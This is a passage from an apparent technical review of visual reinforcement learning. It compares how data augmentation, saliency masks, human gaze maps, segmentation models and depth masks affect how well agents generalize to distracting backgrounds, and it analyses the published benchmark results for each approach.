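The methods differ mainly in where they use the altered image. RAD (reinforcement learning with augmented data) crops every image the agent learns from, including the next image s′, which it uses to compute the critic's target. DrQ (data-regularized Q-learning) shifts images instead of cropping them, and can average the critic's estimates and targets over several shifted copies.

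SODA uses strongly altered images only in a separate task, not to train the actor and critic. In this task, the encoder's features for an altered image are used to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes for the clean image. SVEA applies strong alterations only to images on which the critic makes its estimates, and to only half of those.

| Method | Actor's input | Critic's input | Next image, for the target | Added task |
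|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Cropped | Cropped | Cropped | None |
| DrQ | Shifted | Shifted | Shifted | None |
| SODA | Clean | Clean | Clean | Strongly altered |
| SVEA | Clean | Half clean, half strongly altered | Clean | None |
| SGQN | Clean | Clean and masked | Clean | Strongly altered |

"Clean" here means free of strong alterations, since SODA still crops every image and SVEA still shifts it. MaDi uses altered images in the same places as SVEA. SVEA's critic loss is

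½ (Q(s,a) − y)² + ½ (Q(τ(s),a) − y)²,

where the target *y* comes from the clean next image. Hansen, Su and Wang explain this choice in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the slow copy of the critic values the next image at 40 under one photograph and 60 under another. If we ignore the randomness bonus, the target jumps between 40.6 and 60.4 although nothing in the task has changed. The critic then learns from noise, and the slow copy later takes over its errors.

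On the walking task, SVEA scored 760 when trained with random convolutions and tested with strongly randomized colours. Altering the target as well lowered the test score to 605, even though the training score rose slightly, from 833 to 872. Adding the same convolutions to RAD, which alters everything, lowered its test score from 400 to 246. The standard deviations for the two SVEA variants are large, around 150, so the gap between 760 and 605 is only suggestive. But strong alteration clearly doesn't help in every place it can be applied.

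### Why varying a pixel removes its influence

Suppose the critic's estimate is *b* + *wx*, where *x* is the brightness of one sky pixel, *w* is its weight, and *b* is what the rest of the image contributes. The target is 44, and in the clean training environment the sky always has a brightness of 0.8. The loss is zero when *w* = 8 and *b* = 37.6, and also when *w* = 0 and *b* = 44, so minimizing it doesn't favor the critic that ignores the sky.

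As in the MaDi example, overlays with black or white patches change the sky's brightness to 0.4 or 0.9 while the target stays at 44. Suppose the two are equally likely. The average squared error is

E[(b + wx − y)²] = (b + w·E[x] − y)² + w²·Var(x).

The critic can remove the first term by adjusting *b*. With w = 8 and b = 38.8, its estimates are 42 and 46, which average to the right value. Each is still off by 2, so the loss is 4, which is the second term, 8² × 0.0625. Only a weight of zero removes this term. Gradient descent on it with a learning rate of 1 lowers the weight from 8 to 7 in the first step and to below 0.6 after twenty.

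This argument doesn't depend on a mask, attention map or saliency. The photograph covers the knee too, so the noise also adds to the critic's loss when it uses the knee. But the knee's position and the target both change with the walker's pose, so ignoring the knee would add more to the loss than the noise does. The critic keeps using any pixels informative enough to outweigh the noise, which can include those in the shadow.

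### Robust agents without masks

The simplest test of this explanation is to train plain SAC on images overlaid with photographs, without changing the network or the loss, as Hansen and Wang did. Across their five tasks, SAC averaged 521 on video easy with random cropping and 743 with overlays. SODA, which uses the overlays only in its added task, averaged 810. So most of SODA's improvement over SAC with random cropping came from the overlays.

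Augmentation also helped a simulated robot arm handle visual changes without making it better at the original task. Hansen, Su and Wang trained the arm to push a cube to a mark, then tested it in 25 environments with different camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds. DrQ succeeded 76% of the time in training and 26% in the tests, compared with 72% and 48% for SVEA with random convolutions.

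In another experiment they replaced the convolutional encoder with a vision transformer, which divides the image into 144 patches and relates them through attention layers. On the walking task, a DrQ agent with this encoder scored 920 in training but only 94 with strongly randomized colours, where DrQ's ordinary convolutional encoder scored 520. The same transformer trained with SVEA and random convolutions scored 918 in training and 877 with the randomized colours. The two transformer agents did almost equally well in training, so the difference under randomized colours must come from how the second one used altered images. This shows that adding attention layers isn't enough to make an agent robust. It doesn't count against bottlenecks or saliency masks, because the attention in a vision transformer is soft and no loss pushed it toward a small part of the image.

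### Taking the overlays away from MaDi

Grooten and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on the two explanations, because it tests the mask and the overlays separately and together. The table gives the average return on video hard over six tasks.

| | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| No overlays | 175 (SAC) | 183 |
| Overlays | 481 (SVEA) | 664 (MaDi) |

Overlays alone added 306 points to SAC's score, and the mask alone added 8. Using both added 175 points more than the sum of these two gains. MaDi therefore relies on augmentation as well as reward to find the relevant pixels. Without overlays, the mask raised the score from 21 to 121 on the finger task but lowered it from 168 to 95 on the walking task.

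But augmentation can't explain the difference between 481 and 664, because both agents trained on the same kind of overlays. The experiment supports a joint explanation, in which varied images train the masker to hide the background and the mask then helps more than the varied images would alone.

The overlays could also help MaDi without improving its mask, by making the encoder behind the mask less sensitive to the background. In an experiment on the real robot arm, Grooten and colleagues replaced the overlays with random convolutions. The masks looked slightly clearer, but the agent did slightly worse when videos played behind the target. They think the overlays trained the encoder to be robust, especially early in training, when the unfinished masks let much of each altered image through. If so, a clean-looking mask is a poor guide to how much of the agent's robustness comes from masking.

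### SGQN's masks without photographs

SGQN's consistency loss is the best evidence that a mask can help without overlays, because adding it alone to SAC almost tripled the average score on video hard. Part of that gain came from the agent learning the tasks better. On the cart task, which SAC already learned well, Bertoin and colleagues report that the video hard score rose only from 158 to 228, with a standard deviation of 62, so that improvement is uncertain. The finger task is more convincing, because the score rose from 20 to 352 on video hard but only from 829 to 985 in training.

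It makes sense that this consistency loss worked without overlays and MaDi's mask did not. The loss directly penalizes the critic for depending on the hidden pixels, whereas in MaDi that penalty comes only from the overlaid photographs.

The two explanations are also hard to separate because, as Bertoin and colleagues point out, hiding part of an image is itself a way of altering it. SVEA trains the critic to give an overlaid image the same target value as a clean one, and SGQN trains it to give a masked image the same value as the full one. The consistency loss can therefore be seen as augmentation in which the agent's saliency determines what is altered. Showing that the saliency matters would require a comparison with randomly placed masks of the same size, which the published ablation doesn't include.

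The ablation does allow a similar comparison for SGQN's other loss, mask prediction. Mask prediction and SODA both add a task that uses overlays, but the encoder predicts saliency masks in the first and features in the second. Mask prediction scored 375 on video hard and SODA scored 430. Saliency was therefore no better a target than ordinary features, and the useful part the two methods share is the overlay.

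#### SGQN against SVEA and SODA combined

Bertoin and colleagues combined SVEA and SODA in one agent, which averaged 401 on video hard, against 747 for SGQN. On the task of catching a ball in a cup, it scored 211 and SGQN scored 782.

This makes it unlikely that SGQN works merely because it uses two augmentation losses. But the combination was a weak baseline, because it scored lower than SVEA alone, which scored 468. Its two losses may have interfered with each other or needed different settings. SVEA alone is the better comparison, and repeated runs by different groups show how reliable SGQN's lead over it is. The table gives average returns on video hard for the five tasks that all the groups used.

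| Runs | SODA | SVEA | SGQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method's own designers | 442 | 468 | 748 |
| Bertoin and colleagues | 430 | 468 | 748 |
| Bertoin and colleagues, each action repeated for four steps | 396 | 437 | 688 |
| Grooten and colleagues, each action repeated for four steps | 166 | 461 | 611 |

SGQN's lead over SVEA shrinks from 280 points in the runs by Bertoin and colleagues to 150 in those by Grooten and colleagues. SVEA's score barely changes, so Bertoin and colleagues did not get their larger lead by running SVEA badly. The lead shrinks because SGQN learned less reliably in the runs by Grooten and colleagues. Even in the training environment, it averaged only 694 on the standing task, while SVEA averaged 973. SODA's very low score has a similar cause, since it failed to learn that task at all. SGQN still scores higher than SVEA in every set of runs.

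Better augmentation may close most of the remaining gap. CG2A, a 2023 method that uses no saliency, combines several kinds of augmentation and reduces the conflicts between their gradients. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 736 on video hard, against 747 for SGQN. The two were nearly level on video easy, at 909 and 906, and CG2A led by 926 to 870 with strongly randomized colours.

This is the strongest evidence for the rival explanation, though the scores come from separate experiments whose settings may differ. It implies that an agent can be as robust as SGQN without using SGQN's masks. The masks may still help SGQN, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. In the same comparison, PIE-G, which uses an image encoder pretrained on photographs, averaged 680. SCPL had the highest average, 853, and uses both altered images and saliency masks.

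### Added losses compared with augmentation alone

Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) studied the same issue more broadly in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* and found that researchers often attribute the effects of augmentation to an added loss. They tested many losses whose targets come from the agent's own data. These losses trained agents to recognize two altered copies of an image as the same, reconstruct images, or predict rewards and future features. Another trained them to infer the action from two successive images, the signal that TaskSense later used to train its attention.

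Li and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 steps on six simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task. Of 19 agents with an added loss, 11 did no better than SAC with random cropping alone, and some did worse than SAC without any augmentation. They then used an automated search to find the best mixture of losses and the best augmentation strength. Even the best mixture scored below DrQ overall and only slightly above RAD.

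The score depended on the details of the augmentation. On a running task, it rose and then fell as the researchers cropped windows of the same size from larger and larger images. An added loss can therefore look useful merely because the agent without it was trained with a badly chosen crop.

A real robot arm that had to reach for an object learned nothing useful without augmentation. Random cropping alone worked better than any of the added losses tested on the arm. On seven Atari games, however, augmentation lowered the overall score and an added reconstruction loss raised it. Li and colleagues conclude that no single loss or augmentation works best everywhere.

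These experiments measured how well agents learned their training tasks, not how they coped with new backgrounds, and none of the losses used saliency, so they don't show whether SGQN's masks help on video hard. But they are a reason to distrust any result for an added loss that wasn't compared with well-chosen augmentation alone. MaDi has that comparison because it is SVEA with a masker added. SGQN's comparison with SVEA is less direct because SVEA uses its overlays in a different place.

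### When the training images resemble the test

Augmentation has a problem of its own, because a designer who knows the test can choose training alterations that overlap with the changes in it. Hansen, Su and Wang describe a change of scene at test time as one more alteration, drawn from an unknown set. They expect an agent to generalize when the training alterations are varied enough to overlap with that set.

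Whether by design or by luck, the overlay augmentation resembles the video-background test. Hansen and Wang introduced both in the same paper, and both replace the training background with natural scenes. The overlay photographs and the test videos share no frames, but they are the same kind of image. Average returns over the five tasks show how much the choice of augmentation matters.

| Method and alteration | Strongly randomized colours | Video easy |
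|---|---|---|
| RAD, cropping | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ, shifting | 603 | 578 |
| SODA, random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA, overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, overlay | 889 | 848 |

Random convolutions work well when the test changes colours and much less well on videos, as the matching explanation predicts. But overlays work almost as well as convolutions on the colour test, although a frame blended with a photograph looks nothing like a recoloured scene. Hansen and Wang conclude that strong and varied alterations help in general. They suspect that convolutions transfer poorly to videos because they vary fewer aspects of the image.

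An agent can do badly even when its training images closely resemble the test images. In Hansen and Wang's robot task, an agent trained directly on the test's randomized colours scored 7.8 on that test, while SODA with overlays scored 18.0. Grooten and colleagues found in early trials that agents trained only in front of distracting videos did badly. They think an agent needs some clean images, which SVEA's half-and-half loss provides, to learn the task.

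Grooten and colleagues also trained MaDi with three different alterations, and the results show how much of its score depends on this choice.

| Alteration | Video easy | Video hard | Distracting Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | 863 | 664 | 459 |
| Random convolution | 565 | 156 | 224 |
| Splice | 757 | 751 | 313 |

With random convolutions, MaDi scored lower on video hard than plain SAC, which has no mask or augmentation. MaDi's score varied by almost 600 points depending on the augmentation, more than three times the 183 points that the mask added to SVEA. Splice did best on video hard, scoring almost as high as on video easy. However, someone has to set its thresholds for hue, saturation and brightness using knowledge of the environment's colours, which in effect tells the agent something about which pixels matter. On the Distracting Control Suite, where the agent's own colours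 and the camera angle also change, splice fell well below the overlay.

The designers of saliency-guided agents have used similar knowledge. Bertoin and colleagues switched to random convolutions for their robot tests because these "better match our test environments". They gave SODA and SVEA the same convolutions, so the comparison between methods remains fair, but matching the augmentation to the tests weakens the claim that the agent coped with changes nobody had prepared it for. Sun and colleagues also matched SCPL's augmentation to the test. Its score of 930 on strongly randomized colours comes from agents trained with convolutions, and its score of 853 on video hard comes from agents trained with overlays. The published scores therefore don't show how well a single SCPL agent would handle both kinds of change.

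If an augmentation resembles the test, it can raise the scores of every method that uses it, so the resemblance can't easily explain why one of those methods beats another. The Distracting Control Suite partly tests this, because it turns the camera and recolours the agent, which overlays don't imitate. After training with overlays, SGQN averaged 473 at intensity 0.1, MaDi 459 and SVEA 363. SGQN and MaDi, which use masks, kept a lead of about 100 points over SVEA on a test that the overlaid photographs resemble less closely. All three scored far below the 891 that DrQ averaged in the original environment.

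## Regions supplied from outside by people, segmentation models or depth

Designers can give an agent their knowledge of a task indirectly, by choosing an augmentation that suits the test, or directly, by specifying which pixels matter.

The main argument for supplying regions from outside is that the training data may not show which regions matter. Nothing in *Sonic*'s training levels shows that the timer is irrelevant, but a person who knows what a timer is can rule it out.

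### Human annotations in ViSaRL

*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık) used human annotations to train agents on four simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target and opening a drawer, a faucet and a door. For each task, one annotator clicked on the pixels that seemed relevant in 30 random images, such as the tip of the gripper, the object and the goal. Each click added a small blurred spot to a map of the image's relevant regions. An image took about 25 clicks and 30 to 60 seconds, so annotating a task took 15 to 30 minutes.

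A saliency predictor trained on these maps then labelled 200,000 more images. An encoder received about a quarter of the combined patches from each labelled image and its saliency map, and learned to reconstruct the rest. To reconstruct the map from patches of the image, the encoder has to represent where the important objects are. The encoder was frozen after this pretraining, before reinforcement learning began, so the reward trained only the actor and the critic.

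Liang and colleagues also tried simpler ways of using the maps, training a convolutional encoder along with the agent. The table gives average success rates over the four tasks.

| Encoder | Use of the human maps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | None | 45% |
| Convolutional | Map replaces the image | 5% |
| Convolutional | Map multiplies the image | 35% |
| Convolutional | Map is a fourth channel beside the colours | 58% |
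| Pretrained transformer | None | 47% |
| Pretrained transformer | In pretraining only | 57% |
| Pretrained transformer | In pretraining and afterwards | 65% |

(The last figure is the published average, but the four task scores behind it average 70%.)

Using the maps only in pretraining raised success by 10 percentage points. Success at reaching stayed the same, but success at opening the faucet rose from 19% to 40%, with an uncertainty of 21 points after three runs. Liang and colleagues didn't pretrain an encoder on maps from any other source, so the gain may have come from adding a second reconstruction task, regardless of what the maps showed.

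Masking the image by multiplying it by the map lowered success from 45% to 35%, even though a person had chosen the regions. The uncertainties are about 10 points, so the drop may be due to chance, but the results show no improvement. Liang and colleagues suggest that the encoder had trouble telling similar masked images apart. Adding the map as an extra channel, which hides nothing, raised success to 58%, so in these tasks showing the agent where to look worked better than hiding the rest of the image.

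The objects moved between episodes, but the scene's appearance stayed the same. ViSaRL's results therefore show that human maps help an agent learn, but not whether they help it cope with a new background.

### Where people and trained agents look

If trained agents already attended to the same things as people, human attention maps would add little. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents' attention with people's on six Atari games. The human data came from *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a collection of eye movements and actions from 20 games. The games advanced almost frame by frame, which gave players time to look around.

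Agents get into situations that good players avoid, so Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame. Its maps had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze on new data. They computed the agents' saliency by blurring one spot of the frame at a time and measuring how much the last layer of the agent's network changed.

The correlation between the agents' saliency and predicted human gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after training with PPO. As the agents trained, this agreement correlated with their scores at 0.81 on average. That is weak evidence that human-like attention causes good play, since any two things that improve during training will correlate. Comparing agents trained with different algorithms avoids this problem, and there the correlation between agreement and score was 0.63.

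The disagreements were systematic. Agents attended to more of the screen than people did. People rarely looked at the character they controlled, or at things that would matter only later. In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 or more attended to the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen. Lowering the factor to 0.9 moved their attention to nearby enemies, where people also look, and raised the score by 15%. Yet the oxygen bar matters in the long run, and people glance at it occasionally to keep track.

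A region that people don't look at may therefore still be relevant. For this reason, *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) uses a loss that encourages the agent's attention to cover the regions people look at.

Attending to the right place also doesn't guarantee the right action. Guo and colleagues examined the frames just before an agent lost a life. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agreement with human gaze was lower than usual in these frames, and in one example the agent overlooked an enemy. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, agreement was higher than usual, and the agent attended to the ghost but still ran into it. A better map could help with the first kind of mistake but not the second.

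### Gaze as a mask and as a hint

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on six Atari games with masks over the encoded image to test what happens when an agent sees only what people look at. One mask kept the regions where a model predicted that people had looked in the last three seconds. Another came from a network that learned to predict human players' actions from as few features as possible. Both kept 16% of the features on average. The results below use a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent with no mask scores 1.

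| Mask | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 0.52 |
| Features that predict human actions | 1.10 |
| The reverse of the action-based mask | 0.68 |

The gaze mask did worse than the reversed mask, which was designed to hide the useful features but also let through far more of the image. A likely reason is that people don't need to look directly at everything they use. In *Space Invaders*, they mostly watch the aliens, and they remember where their own cannon is or see it from the corner of an eye. An agent that receives only the regions people look at may be unable to locate its own cannon.

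The action-based mask avoided this problem, but its lead over the unmasked agent isn't statistically significant. Krauss and Yairi also point out that the network that produces the mask takes the whole frame as input, so hidden regions can still influence which features it keeps. Before training, they removed score displays and other interface elements from the games by hand, so the experiment can't show whether maps learned from human play would leave out something like *Sonic*'s timer.

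Gaze worked better as a hint. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded 12,000 demonstrations, about 100 hours in all, from people who controlled a robot while an eye tracker followed their gaze on the robot's camera image. The robot then learned to imitate them, with an added penalty

λ·D_KL(G ‖ S),

where G is the share of human gaze on each patch of the image and S is the share of the robot's attention there. The penalty applies only in training, and the robot always receives the full image. On 18 real tasks, success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

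On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also replaced the human gaze with other targets, a control that ViSaRL lacks.

| Target for the robot's attention | Success |
|---|---|
| No target | 59.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Output of an existing gaze-estimation model | 67.2% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |

Arbitrary targets hurt performance, so the gain depended on where the gaze fell, not just on having a penalty. The existing model, which needs no eye tracker, provided just over half of the gain. The weight λ also had to be small. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered success to 58.0%, slightly below the rate for the robot with no target, and a weight of 10 lowered it to 38.0%.

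Gaze raised the success rate by about the same amount in familiar and altered scenes. The rate rose from 55.8% to 66.8% in the original scenes, and from 40.3% to 50.3% when objects moved, changed appearance or had unfamiliar things beside them. With gaze, the robot kept 75% of its success rate in the altered scenes, compared with 72% without gaze, so the robot became better at the tasks in general and only slightly less sensitive to changes.

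Even recorded gaze is incomplete. The robot used three cameras, but the operator watched one at a time, so Pani and colleagues projected each gaze point into the other views. The projection failed for 29% of the targets on the right wrist camera and 21% on the left. In those cases they used the centre of the image as the target, although using the centre for every target was harmful.

### Segmentation without knowledge of the task

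Segmentation models can outline objects in new images without new labels, which makes them a cheap substitute for annotators. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) used one in *Segment to Focus* to learn from videos with no recorded actions. They built on LAPO, an existing method with two networks. The first compresses the change between two frames into a short code, called a latent action, and the second predicts the next frame from the current frame and the code. A small set of labelled examples is later used to translate the codes into real actions. When a video plays behind the agent, the codes end up encoding the background's motion.

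MaskLAM, their method, counts prediction errors only on the agent's pixels:

L = ‖M ⊙ (ô − o)‖² / ‖M‖₁.

Here o is the real next frame, ô is the predicted one, and M is 1 on the agent and 0 elsewhere, so ‖M‖₁ is the number of agent pixels. Suppose the agent fills 400 of the 4,096 pixels in a frame, and the squared error is 0.01 per pixel on the agent and 0.04 elsewhere. The agent then contributes 4 to the total error and the background about 148, so without a mask, training mostly improves the prediction of the background. With the mask, the loss is 4/400 = 0.01, and predicting the background better can't lower it.

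Fechner and colleagues compared exact masks from the simulator with masks from SAM 2.1, a general-purpose segmentation model. The scores below come from scenes with moving video backgrounds and are fractions of an expert's score.

| Method | Return, four control tasks | Success, ten manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO, no mask | 0.076 | 0.636 |
| LAPO with scenes split into object slots | 0.045 | 0.827 |
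| MaskLAM, SAM masks | 0.358 | 0.832 |
| MaskLAM, exact masks | 0.378 | 0.843 |

The SAM masks worked almost as well as the exact ones. When Fechner and colleagues shrank or expanded the exact masks by up to three pixels, the codes still matched the true actions better than those of the other methods that train without action labels. On the manipulation tasks, though, object slots did nearly as well as either kind of mask. These agents imitated recorded behaviour and trained with the same kind of distractors they faced in testing, so their scores aren't comparable with those on video hard.

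SAM can't identify which object is the agent, so someone has to draw a box around it in the first frame. A body is easy to box, but a mask of the body leaves out goals and tools. Fechner and colleagues therefore apply the mask to the loss and give the networks the whole frame. The input then includes the goal, but also the shadow, which the policy can still use.

A system has to know the task to choose which objects matter. For example, a carrot matters if the robot has to lift it, but not if the robot has to dice a tomato. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, to make this choice. The model infers the task from frames of a demonstration and lists the objects. A separate detector finds them, and the model then picks those that explain the expert's action. Training penalizes the robot's network for activity outside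 the chosen regions.

They tested the method with planted proxy features. In a driving simulator, icons at the top of each frame showed the previous steering and braking, much as *Sonic*'s timer shows progress. On unfamiliar routes, the method's driving score was 26.8 with the icons and 30.2 without them. In every comparison it outscored six methods that used human gaze, though without the icons its lead was about two points, less than the standard error. On a real robot arm with distracting objects in the background, it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, and plain imitation succeeded in 1 of 20. Without the distractors, it succeeded in 15 and plain imitation in 7.

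This is good evidence that outside knowledge can stop a robot from depending on irrelevant objects. But the pipeline can also miss relevant ones. Its detector failed to find the robot's gripper, so Gong and colleagues had to train another detector for it. The language model is also given the expert's action before it picks the objects, and an agent that learns from reward has no expert to provide that action.

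### Depth as a partial guide

Depth cameras measure the distance to each point in a scene, and repainting a wall doesn't change that distance. *DeGuV* therefore uses a small network to turn the depth image into a mask for the colour image. The critic's loss trains the mask, as in MaDi, so the reward still determines which parts of the scene to keep.

The agents were trained on four simulated robot tasks and tested with new textures, colours and lighting at three levels of difficulty. The average return includes results from the training environment.

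| Method | Average return | Share of training return kept in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 168 | 50% |
| SVEA | 196 | 43% |
| MaDi | 200 | 46% |
| DeGuV | 311 | 83% |

In an example from a lifting task, DeGuV's mask left 16% of the image visible at both the easy and hard levels, while MaDi's left 76% visible at the easy level and 54% at the hard one. This fits the idea that a mask computed from colours changes when the colours do.

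But DeGuV also adds a contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to give an image and its altered copy similar features. CURL, a contrastive method without a mask, kept 56% of its training return in the same tests, more than MaDi did. Part of DeGuV's advantage may therefore come from this loss. DeGuV's designers didn't test the depth mask without it. Training MaDi with the same loss and augmentations would show what depth contributes.

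Depth also helps because a shadow or a printed timer has no depth of its own. The mask therefore can't follow a shadow across the floor, although it may leave the floor visible. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a red block from a blue one of the same shape. Real depth cameras are also noisy, and DeGuV had to filter the images before using them on a robot.

### The missing comparison

A search found no study that trains the same agent on its own saliency and on human maps with everything else equal. Krauss and Yairi came closest. They also extracted maps from the recorded play of trained agents, but used only the human-derived maps as masks. The lack of a direct test is more noticeable because Lee and colleagues present their return-guided attention as an alternative to gaze supervision like ViSaRL's.

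SGQN's consistency loss would suit such a test because it accepts any mask. One group of agents would use masks from their own saliency, and another would use masks from a predictor trained on human annotations. A third would use the human masks assigned to the wrong frames, to check whether their content matters. All the masks should keep the same share of pixels, which is already set by hand for each type of task in SGQN. The agents would also need the same overlays and number of training runs.

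One test would be video hard. The other should include a planted timer that tracks progress during training and shows random numbers during testing. If the human masks helped only with the timer, outside knowledge would be worth adding mainly where the reward can't separate a proxy feature from an intended one. If they also helped on video hard, the agent's own saliency would be a poor guide even for ordinary backgrounds. The annotators should finish before they learn what the tests will change, or their maps could be fitted to the tests, as some augmentations are.

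## Does sparse reliance cause the gain?

Other rival explanations besides augmentation could account for the success of agents with masks. An agent may do better in unfamiliar scenes because it learned the task better, or because a person chose a good setting for its mask. A mask might also help equally wherever it falls on the image.

### Better learning or better transfer

SGQN outscores plain SAC on video hard partly because it scores higher in training and partly because it keeps more of that score. In Bertoin and colleagues' runs, SAC scored 543 in training and kept 23.2% of that on video hard, which gives 126. SGQN scored 938 and kept 79.6%, which gives 747. If SAC had trained as well as SGQN but still kept only 23.2%, it would have scored 218, so better training would account for 92 of the 621 points between them. If SAC had instead kept 79.6% of its own training score, it would have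 scored 432, which leaves 315 points for better training. Better training therefore explains between 15% and 51% of the gain, depending on whether the calculation changes the training score or the percentage kept first.

The results for individual tasks are more informative than the averages. The table shows the share of its training score that each agent in the ablation kept on video hard.

| Task | SAC | SAC with consistency loss | SAC with mask prediction | SGQN (both) |
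|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 43% | 77% | 24% | 79% |
| Stand | 49% | 81% | 80% | 89% |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 36% | 25% | 21% | 81% |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 19% | 26% | 34% | 65% |
| Spin an object with a finger | 2% | 36% | 39% | 83% |

On the walking task, the agent with only the consistency loss scored 449 in training, less than half the 934 of the agent with only mask prediction, but it scored higher on video hard, 344 to 226. On this task, the consistency loss mainly improved transfer, while mask prediction mainly improved learning. On the ball task, agents with either loss alone kept a smaller share of their training score than SAC did, but SAC scored only 284 in training, so it had little performance to lose.

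The clearest evidence against the training explanation comes from Grooten and colleagues, who reran SGQN when they tested MaDi. SGQN and SVEA both trained with overlays. On the finger task, SGQN scored lower than SVEA in training (597 vs. 711) but much higher with the new background in video hard (554 vs. 154).

Agents with good training scores aren't necessarily robust, either. DrQ had the highest average training score in the same experiments, 891, but kept only 20% of it on video hard. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight methods on a broader set of tasks and reached the same conclusion. DrQ-v2 and CURL learned quickly and often ended training with better scores, but they did poorly in changed scenes.

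### Sparse gates on training levels

The evidence for sparse attention is harder to interpret because, in Horsch and colleagues' Procgen experiments, the gated agent usually beat the ungated one by more on the training levels than on the unseen ones. The table shows how much the gates added to each return, and the gap between training and unseen returns with and without them.

| Game | Gain in training | Gain on unseen levels | Gap without gates | Gap with gates |
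|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 12.09 | 10.29 | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Starpilot | 11.34 | 9.69 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Dodgeball | 7.91 | 7.10 | 1.48 | 2.29 |
| Chaser | 6.14 | 6.02 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Maze | 3.99 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 4.36 |
| Heist | 1.90 | 1.50 | 3.84 | 4.24 |
| Climber | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.98 | 2.43 |
| Fruitbot | 1.04 | 0.67 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| Leaper | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Coinrun | −0.17 | 0.42 | 1.26 | 0.67 |

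The gap widened in eight of the ten games. In dodgeball, the training return rose from 5.33 to 13.24, and about 90% of that improvement carried over to unseen levels. The gates helped the agent learn dodgeball, but this result alone doesn't show that they made its skill more general.

In maze, the ungated agent barely learned the training levels, so there was almost no gap between its returns on training and unseen levels. The gated agent nearly mastered the training levels, but only 13% of that improvement carried over to unseen ones. Return on unseen levels still rose slightly, so the wider gap doesn't mean the gates did harm. A fairer comparison is with the plain CNN agent, which learned the training levels almost as well as the gated agent, scoring 9.26 against 9.77. On unseen mazes, the CNN scored 4.69 and the gated agent 5.41. This suggests a modest benefit for generalization, but only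 the gated agent has attention layers, so the gates may not explain the whole difference.

Leaper and coinrun come closest to isolating transfer, because the gates hardly changed the training return in these games. Returns on unseen levels rose by 0.23 and 0.42, each about twice the combined standard error. Both gains are much smaller than the headline result in dodgeball.

Sparse reliance could be why the agent trained better. An agent that uses only what all 200 training levels have in common doesn't have to learn each level separately, so it may improve faster on all of them. In that case, subtracting the training gain would remove part of the effect we want to measure. Horsch and colleagues could partly separate the effect of sparse reliance from the effect of better training by saving copies of each agent during training and comparing copies with the same training return.

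### How much of the image to hide

If using less of the image makes an agent more robust, its score should depend on how much the mask hides. Horsch and colleagues varied α, the target fraction of open paths through the attention network. They expected α = 1 to match the ungated agent, lower values to help where the right action depends on only a few things, and very low values to hurt by removing necessary information.

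In dodgeball, every degree of sparsity that Horsch and colleagues tried improved the return on unseen levels. In maze, where the agent needs to see most of the walls, sparsity helped much less. Both results fit the theory. But the amount of narrowing made little difference over a wide range of α, which they count as a practical advantage. A little narrowing may be enough, or the agent may benefit partly from the noise that randomly drawn gates add to training. Testing an agent whose gates close equally often but at random would help to distinguish these explanations.

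SGQN has a similar setting, the quantile ρ. Bertoin and colleagues chose its value for each type of task "after a quick visual search" of masks made with different values. They then tested 0.98, their choice for the cart and ball tasks, against 0.95, their choice for the others.

| Task and test | Top 2% of pixels (ρ = 0.98) | Top 5% of pixels (ρ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, video easy | 950 | 905 |
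| Ball, video hard | 782 | 789 |
| Cart, video easy | 761 | 705 |
| Cart, video hard | 569 | 457 |

(The main experiment gives 544 for the cart task on video hard with ρ = 0.98.)

The choice of quantile made no difference to the ball task on video hard, but the better quantile scored 112 points higher on the cart task. SVEA scored about 400 there, so the better quantile accounts for roughly two thirds of SGQN's lead. Chance could produce the remaining lead of about 56 points with five runs.

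This tuning brings some human judgement into a method that is supposed to find the relevant pixels by itself. A person who picks the quantile at which the mask neatly covers the cart and pole is using knowledge of what matters in the task. One quantile per task carries far less information than the clicks of ViSaRL's annotators and doesn't specify where the agent should look, but choosing it this way can favour masks that look right to a person. Bertoin and colleagues used 0.95 without further tuning for their robot arms, and SGQN still did well on the reaching task.

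Other methods also tolerate a range of settings, within limits. *Focus On What Matters* (2024) describes SMG, which separates the foreground of each image from its background and needs a target for the foreground's size. On the walking task, targets between 4% and 8% of the image gave similar scores, but a target that was too small produced an inaccurate foreground. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) reports that hiding too little leaves redundant information and hiding too much removes information the agent needs. The amount hidden seemed to matter more on harder tasks, though each setting had only three runs.

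### Evidence for using more of the image

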